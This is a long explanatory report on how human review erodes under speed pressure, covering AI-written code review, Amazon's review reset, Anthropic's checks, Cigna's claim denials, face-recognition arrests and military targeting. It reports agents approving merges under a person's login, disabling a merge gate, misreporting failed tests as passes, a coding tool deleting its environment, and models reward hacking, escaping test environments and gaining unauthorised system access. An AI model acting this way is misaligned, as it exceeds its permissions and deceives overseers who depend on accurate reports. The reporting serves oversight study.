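Studies disagree on whether AI-written code goes through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference.

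Inspecting individual changes doesn't settle whether people read the code either. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agent-written changes. In 79 percent, the researchers saw no feedback that led to a revision and no edits by a reviewer. Someone may still have read those changes, since good code may need no revision. The results also varied greatly by tool, with reviewers intervening in 29 of 49 changes by GitHub's Copilot but in only one of 167 by OpenAI's Codex.

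In some projects, agents face a stricter check than people do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written changes handled by the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35 percent of the agents' changes and 53 percent of the humans'. Among changes without such approval, 12 percent of the agents' and 61 percent of the humans' were merged, mostly because human authors merged their own work. Agents couldn't do that as easily, so their changes depended more on someone else's approval.

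### Approvals that an agent gave in a person's name

The situation is different when the agent has a person's login. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes his company, Bashi AI, a three-engineer London start-up that builds credit-analysis software. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a firm protects its customers' data, and wanted to show that someone other than the author had approved every change.

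From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding routine updates by bots, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, or 27 percent, the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account, which GitHub recorded as an ordinary approval by him. Sometimes the agent was passing on his decision and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent, but he kept no record of which.

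The agents could also bypass the gate. Some switched it off for individual merges during an earlier security fix. A script they used recorded failed tests as passes, and one agent merged a chain of changes through unprotected branches in under a minute.

The team understandably ended up delegating the reading of merges. The company went from about 46 merges a week during setup to about 127 a week afterwards. At ten minutes each, reading them all would have taken 21 hours a week, and the three people on the team also had to build a product.

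Manji recommends recording who made the decision separately from whose account submitted it, and keeping agents away from credentials that can change the gate. He also wrote a simple check, which an organisation can run on a schedule, to confirm from the platform's records that the approval and the passing test both came before the merge and applied to the exact version merged. The check can't show whether a person made the decision, but it found the merges where the gate had been off or a script had misreported a test.

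This is one very small company, and the paper's author ran the process, but the case raises a doubt about every study that counts human reviews by account. One such study, by He and colleagues, removed accounts whose names or behaviour looked automated. That might not catch an agent using a person's login, so the study's figure of 68 percent could be too high.

Bashi's engineers said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the changed code. Yang and colleagues found AI reviewers weakest at this kind of check, so it is a sensible use of whatever human time is left.

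### Amazon's 90-day reset

Amazon went the other way in March 2026 and added human review, though what it added, and why, is partly in dispute.

After a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff by email that the site's availability had "not been good recently". According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on documents obtained by the Financial Times, a briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Junior and mid-level engineers would reportedly need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing such a rule.

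Other reports describe a temporary rule for about 335 critical systems, including ordering and payments. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* quotes internal documents that call for "controlled friction" in changes to these systems. NDTV reports that engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it.

Amazon denies that any of the incidents involved AI-written code and says that only one involved an AI tool, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages*, a summary of press coverage. In that incident, an AI agent gave inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki. The summary also reports that the internal documents first mentioned AI-assisted changes and that someone then deleted the mention.

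Job cuts may have been a more ordinary cause. In the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, several engineers blamed them for a rise in urgent incidents. The article also describes an earlier failure at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, where engineers had let its Kiro coding tool make changes. The tool deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which interrupted a cost calculator for 13 hours. Amazon called this an "extremely limited event".

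The dispute matters for anyone copying the rule. If Amazon is right about the wiki, senior sign-off on AI-written code would not have applied to the one incident that involved AI, because a person wrote that code. A two-person rule for critical systems would have applied, since it covers code no matter who writes it, but a second engineer who consulted the same wiki might have approved the change too. If the job cuts were the problem, the rule gave a smaller staff twice as much reviewing to do.

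The 90 days would have ended in June 2026. These reports date from the start of the reset, so they don't show whether outages fell or whether Amazon kept the second review. A fall in outages would be hard to interpret, because companies tend to introduce rules like this after an unusually bad spell, which is often followed by a better one regardless of what anyone does. A comparison with Amazon's less critical systems over the same months would be more informative.

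### Human checks at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than most companies about where its own human checks fell behind. Nearly all of it is self-reported.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Human review has become "a new bottleneck". Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, described the same shift to Fortune (2026) and said that Anthropic had responded with a team of Claude instances. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge.

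Anthropic does not report what share of changes a person also reads, or how many bugs those people find. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell whether the automated reviewer supports human review or has largely replaced it.

#### Training tasks

Anthropic is more open about a different kind of checking. Its models are trained partly in "environments", which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If a task has a flaw, the model may learn to get a high score by cheating. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to rule on each flag, and flaws began to appear faster than people could handle them.

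In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before it returned to training. Over 10 percent of environments had problems. In this case, at least, Anthropic delayed work so it could be reviewed, unlike the company with the doubling target, which let work bypass its reviewers.

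Even with human review, some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It could also have someone recheck a random sample of dismissals.

These errors can be harmful. To see what such flaws do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

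#### Safety tests

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests should have had no internet connection, but someone had left one open in an outside partner's set-up. In a letter to the company, the Office of US Rep. Casar noted that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

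Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find a few dangerous errors. A random 10 percent of transcripts has about a 27 percent chance (1 − 0.9³) of including at least one of three incidents.

During its own tests, the company now runs a monitor that blocks any attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed. This check takes much less work than reviewing thousands of transcripts, and it happens before any harm is done.

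### What to do when a speed target arrives

He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review coverage and depth alongside the output target, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitor the code that people no longer review. Nobody seems to have tested all three measures together.

Managers should calculate the review target before they announce the output target. At the company in the study, output grew about twice as much as the number of reviewers. To keep the same share of reviews with comments, the company would have needed twice as many reviewers as it ended up with, or twice as many written reviews from each. Managers who see that figure beforehand can hire or train reviewers, lower the output target, or accept less human review and say so openly. The review target should count comments rather than approvals, because approvals are the easiest thing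 for a busy reviewer to produce. Comments are only a little better, and people can pad them too, so the organisation should also set a target for seeded errors found.

Which changes may skip human review should depend on what a mistake would do. A person should always review changes to payments, access rights or data deletion, whether a person or an AI wrote them. A change to the wording of an internal help page can go through on automated review. Before relying on the automated reviewer, the company should test it on changes that caused its own past incidents, as Anthropic did. Yang and colleagues also recommend that companies build such a test from their own code. A company whose automated reviewer finds a third of those bugs should let far fewer changes skip human review than one whose reviewer finds three quarters.

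The company also has to make sure that "human review" is done by a person. Agents need their own accounts, without permission to change the gate. The platform's settings are worth checking too because, as Manji points out, GitHub's Copilot reviewer can now give approvals that count towards the required number.

The company can keep a list of the parts of its code that have changed in the past three months without any human review, and show it to whoever would have to repair them at night. It should report the number of unreviewed changes as well as the percentage, since a fall in review coverage from 89 to 68 percent sounds much milder than a ninefold rise in unreviewed changes. It should also measure cycle times separately for changes that go through review and changes that skip it. Otherwise, a review queue that people are avoiding will look like one that has cleared. Each month, someone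 should carefully review a random sample of at least 59 changes that skipped review, which is the number the earlier formula gives for an error rate of 5 percent.

Finally, managers should decide in advance when they would suspend the output target. The trigger might be a certain number of serious errors in the monthly sample, or a wait for review of critical changes that stays above three days for two weeks. Anthropic did stop changes to its training environments for a month, but only after flaws were appearing faster than its reviewers could catch them. If the limit is already set, a team lead can call a halt without first winning an argument about the deadline.

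## Speed pressure in insurance, policing and military targeting

When an insurer's doctor, a detective or an intelligence officer approves a machine's output without checking it, the harm usually falls on someone outside the organisation, who may never learn that a machine was involved. A software company that merges a bad change, by contrast, suffers much of the harm itself and can often undo it.

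### Cigna's claim denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. In 2023, ProPublica and another news outlet, The Capitol Forum, reported how Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, handled these reviews for routine tests. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts as a reason for the test. Cigna pays the claims that pass and sends the rest to its medical directors, who are doctors, for denial. Former employees said that these doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

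According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At two minutes per denial, the work would have taken 10,000 hours, enough to occupy about 39 doctors for six hours every working day. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months, or about 2,800 per working day.

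Cigna had a financial reason to avoid proper reviews. Former executives said that a denial involving a nurse and a medical director could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna had therefore been paying such claims unchecked, which was sensible by the break-even test. With PxDx, Cigna still spent almost nothing on checking, but it now refused mismatched claims by default instead of paying them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, its staff expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. They acknowledged that patients might pay more out of pocket, and Cigna added the test.

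Appeals were unlikely to expose many mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal. One patient who did was a doctor whose plan had refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

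ProPublica's documents show the pace of the 300,000 denials but not how many were wrong. A computer can apply a simple coding rule correctly without a doctor's help, but a doctor who doesn't open the file can't find a patient whose circumstances justify an exception.

#### Cigna's reply

Cigna published a statement accusing the press of "gross mischaracterizations". It said PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, used no algorithms or artificial intelligence, and automatically approved 94 percent of the claims it examined. Medical directors reviewed the mismatches, and a doctor could resubmit a claim with a corrected diagnosis code. Cigna also said its medical directors had no incentive to deny claims, and that the savings went to its clients, such as employers, and their members.

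The 94 percent figure is compatible with ProPublica's count of 300,000 denials in two months. If PxDx refused the other 6 percent of claims, it would have processed about 5 million in that time. But the legal requirement applies to the claims Cigna refuses, and the statement doesn't specify how long a medical director spends on each one. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that PxDx cases were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

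Cigna's stronger argument is that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. The company also said that doctors in its network should not bill the patient for a test it refused to pay for. In those cases the doctor or laboratory bears the loss instead of Cigna.

#### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, the judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California wrote in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

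The judge let some plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna had broken California law and its duties to plan members. The members' plans allegedly promised a review by a medical director, and according to Courthouse News, the judge did not accept that Cigna could keep this promise by having a medical director push a button. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

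Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that none of the three had received one. The plaintiffs suspected Cigna of concealing PxDx's role but had no evidence. A fourth plaintiff's letter mentioned PxDx, but he said he learned of Cigna's use of it only from ProPublica's article. Patients evidently find it hard to tell what kind of review their claims received.

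In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, only two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October the California plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027 and has not yet decided what Cigna's doctors did. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

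#### What physician-review laws demand

The California provision in the Cigna case allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to issue a denial on grounds of medical necessity. It doesn't set a minimum review time or list what the reviewer must read.

Legislators have since written more detailed rules. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (2024) prohibits insurers from letting an AI tool deny care on medical grounds, and requires the physician making the decision to consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, links the ProPublica article to inquiries in both houses of Congress.

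Both laws imply some depth of review, since a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds can't have considered anyone's history, but neither sets a minimum number of minutes. A fixed minimum would be crude, because some claims are simple, but a legislature could copy the cervical smear rules and limit how many denials a doctor may sign in a day. An inspector could check that limit from the insurer's own logs, and could find a doctor who signed 2,800 denials in a day in breach without having to settle what "individually" means.

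State laws also do not cover many patients. Large American employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Federal law generally exempts these self-funded plans from state insurance rules, so a stricter state law would do little for the people in them.

### Face recognition and the missing evidence

Police use face recognition to search for an unknown suspect. A detective submits a picture, often a still from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces from a database. Departments commonly have a rule that a match is only a lead, so the detective must find independent evidence linking the person to the crime before arresting anyone.

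The rule is needed because a search of a large database can find innocent people who look like the suspect:

expected innocent matches = photos in the database × chance that a random photo matches.

A search of 10 million photos, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, produces ten false matches on average. If the offender is not in the database, every match is an innocent person.

*Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025), examined 23 police departments with detailed records of their use of face recognition. Fifteen, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The reporters also counted at least eight people nationwide whom police had wrongfully arrested after a match. Officers could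 probably have ruled out most of them with basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos.

The rate of 15 out of 23, or 65 percent, can't be applied to American police in general, because most departments don't keep records that anyone could examine in this way. Departments with good records may also follow their rules more closely than the rest. The count of eight wrongful arrests is incomplete, because police often don't disclose that they used face recognition.

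The software returns candidates within seconds, but using it doesn't require the detective to make an arrest that day. Caseloads and pressure to close cases may well encourage shortcuts. However, these detectives usually had far more time than Cigna's doctors and still skipped the check, so more time alone may not have been enough.

#### When a witness repeats the machine's mistake

Some detectives looked for corroboration, but from a source that was not independent. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition had matched an old driving licence photo of him to a blurry security video. A detective then put his picture in a photo lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on that video. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime he had not committed.

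The lineup was likely to repeat the software's error, even though it looked like a second check. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and a witness who remembers that man will tend to choose the same lookalike. In terms of the earlier formula, the two checks had highly correlated misses, as when one nurse tells another what dose to expect.

In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a facial recognition match and a lineup. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, not the software. That is partly true, but a department that gives detectives a tool for finding lookalikes also has to tell them which evidence can corroborate the result.

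In June 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Williams and agreed that its police may no longer arrest someone solely on a face recognition result, or on a lineup that follows directly from one. Police need independent evidence before they hold the lineup. The city also agreed to audit its cases back to 2017. In October 2024, Maryland introduced a statewide rule that a match cannot be the only basis for probable cause, the legal threshold for an arrest.

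These reforms came before the Post's investigation, and other departments can still keep weaker rules. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert, after face recognition and a lineup pointed to him. According to the New York Times, he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away. The department replied that it never makes an arrest on face recognition alone. That may be accurate, since it also had the lineup, but in its reply the department didn't say whether the lineup was independent of the face recognition match.

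### Human approval of machine-suggested targets

The main US policy on human judgment in the use of force is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive sets no minimum time for that judgment and doesn't require a person to approve every target. It covers weapons, but much of the AI now used in targeting is software that suggests targets to people, who then order the strike. Those people must still follow the laws of war, which require feasible precautions to verify a target, but what is feasible depends on the time available.

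In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for adopting military AI much faster. It created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, such as internal rules on testing and approval. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The directive on human judgement is also department policy rather than statute, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. This doesn't mean that the board has waived the directive or could do so alone.

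*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how fast military targeting has become. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors to help identify targets. In an earlier trial, a 20-person army unit using the system performed about as well as a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff had in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. These figures cover the whole process, so they don't show how long a commander thinks before approving a strike.

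#### The reports about Lavender

The best-known figure for approval time comes from Israel's war in Gaza. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation in the Israeli magazine +972, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked people as suspected militants. The officers said that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the main check was whether the target was a man. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a "stamp of approval".

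The officers also said that early in the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct. The army then allowed much wider use of Lavender's lists. But the sample check did not remove the errors from the rest of the list. If a tenth of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly selected, that was about 3,700 people.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said its systems were databases and tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target met the legal requirements. Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of approvals within seconds "likely incorrect", citing later Washington Post reporting. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Talbert calls the reporting politically contested.

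The officers described their own conduct to a magazine that could compare their accounts. But outsiders can't question them or see the logs, and practice may have varied between units and over time. The 20-second figure is one officer's account, not a measured average like Cigna's 1.2 seconds. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the fault lay less with hurried individuals than with the standard their commanders set. A more careful reviewer would not have corrected that, because they would have applied the same standard.

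#### Testing future officers

Kahn and colleagues also tested whether soldiers are unusually prone to following a machine's bad advice. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022.

Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, and the participant could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. For trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

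The cadets also took more notice of how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still going on. The description made almost no difference to how often the public changed their answers.

The result is encouraging but doesn't prove that military training works. In practice rounds, the cadets got 77 percent of the aircraft right, while the public got 52 percent, which is close to guessing and gave them good reason to take advice. The groups still responded differently to advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they differed in other ways, and the surveys were three years apart.

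The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would suggest widespread distrust, but this figure is probably too high. The number of trials analyzed almost exactly matches a count of every easier round with AI advice, including rounds where the participant already agreed with the AI. Keeping a right answer in those rounds is not a rejection of the advice.

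The exercise also had people answer before they saw the recommendation, a design that reduced automation bias in the meal experiment. Targeting software that shows a suggested target first might mislead the same cadets more often. Students who judge silhouettes for a little course credit are also under much less strain than an officer who has to approve dozens of strikes in a shift.

#### Whether approval at this speed means anything

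Talbert objects to fast approval because of both automation bias and what he calls the "triage trap", in which the software shows a commander only one possible target. A commander who sees three targets and picks the one the software ranks highest can still reconsider the other two. With only one on the screen, the commander has no alternatives to weigh. More time would not help much, because the commander would spend it looking at the same target. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when the software has to show competing explanations, other targets or the uncertainty in its output.

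Haste can also harm the side that hurries. Talbert cites the Patriot missile crews who in 2003 trusted an automated classification over human observations that contradicted it, which contributed to the downing of two friendly aircraft. He also describes reports of Chinese exercises in which one side struck decoys while the real threats moved freely, and it lost about half its forces.

The counterargument is that delay can kill. A missile may arrive before anyone has confirmed that it is a missile, and a swarm of drones can attack faster than people can choose which to shoot down. Talbert accepts that in such cases machines may need to act before humans can. Human judgement isn't always safer. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, and the crew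 overrode the system under extreme stress.

The argument that human checks take too long is strong for defence against incoming weapons. It is much weaker for a planned strike on a building or a named person, because a commander can often wait, although some targets move. Supporters of faster targeting sometimes use missile defence to justify speed in planned strikes. When no human could approve a missile-defence launch in time, requiring approval adds nothing and leaves an operator to take the blame. People can do more good beforehand by testing the system and deciding where it may fire and who can switch it off. For planned strikes, the officer needs enough time and evidence to be able to reject the strike.

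### How the three settings compare

| | Pace | Who bore the cost of an error | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 1.2 seconds per denial, from internal documents | The patient, or the doctor or laboratory that went unpaid | A denial letter with a doctor's signature |
| Policing | Seconds for the search, usually much longer before the arrest | The person arrested | Often nothing, unless police disclosed the search |
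| Military targeting | About 20 seconds per target, from one anonymous officer | The people at or near the target | Almost nothing |

The reviewers skipped different parts of the work. Cigna's doctors approved every denial but reportedly gave each one almost no attention. The detectives had time to examine the match but did not gather the evidence their rules called for, or gathered evidence that depended on the match. If the Lavender reports are right, the officers did a quick check that could find only one kind of error. A minimum review time would have slowed Cigna's doctors but would not have fixed the Detroit lineups.

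In all three settings, the people who saved time by skipping the check did not suffer the consequences of the mistakes, and the people who did had trouble contesting them. A patient may decide that a $350 bill is not worth disputing. Someone wrongly arrested has the best chance of exposing the error, because they have a lawyer and a court date, but they may spend days or months in jail first. People killed in a mistaken strike cannot contest it, and their families have no access to the targeting records.

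Outsiders learned of the skipped checks from a leaked spreadsheet, police files obtained by reporters, and officers who spoke anonymously. The patients' lawyers also got Cigna's documents, but only after three years of litigation. A regulator with routine access to review times could have spotted 2,800 denials a day within a month. In every case that began with a match, police departments could give defence lawyers the search result and a list of the other evidence. Armed forces can let an inspector outside the chain of command read their targeting logs, even though they can't publish them during a war.
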